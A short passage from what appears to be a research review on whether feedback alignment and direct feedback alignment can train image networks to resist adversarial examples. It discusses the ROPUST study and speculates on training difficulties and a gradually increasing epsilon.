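No published experiment appears to have used FA or DFA to train a network adversarially from the start. The closest is ROPUST, in which Cappelli and colleagues used DFA to train one new layer on top of networks that were already robust. They trained that layer only on unaltered images, not on adversarial examples.

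Random feedback might struggle to train a robust network, because the best adversarially trained networks are deep and convolutional, which is where random feedback works worst. Adversarial examples also keep the network's predictions uncertain for longer. When Refinetti and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels, DFA networks at first assigned all classes about equal probability, and alignment started only after this stage. Strong adversarial examples could cause a similar delay, so training might have to start with a small $\epsilon$ and increase it gradually.
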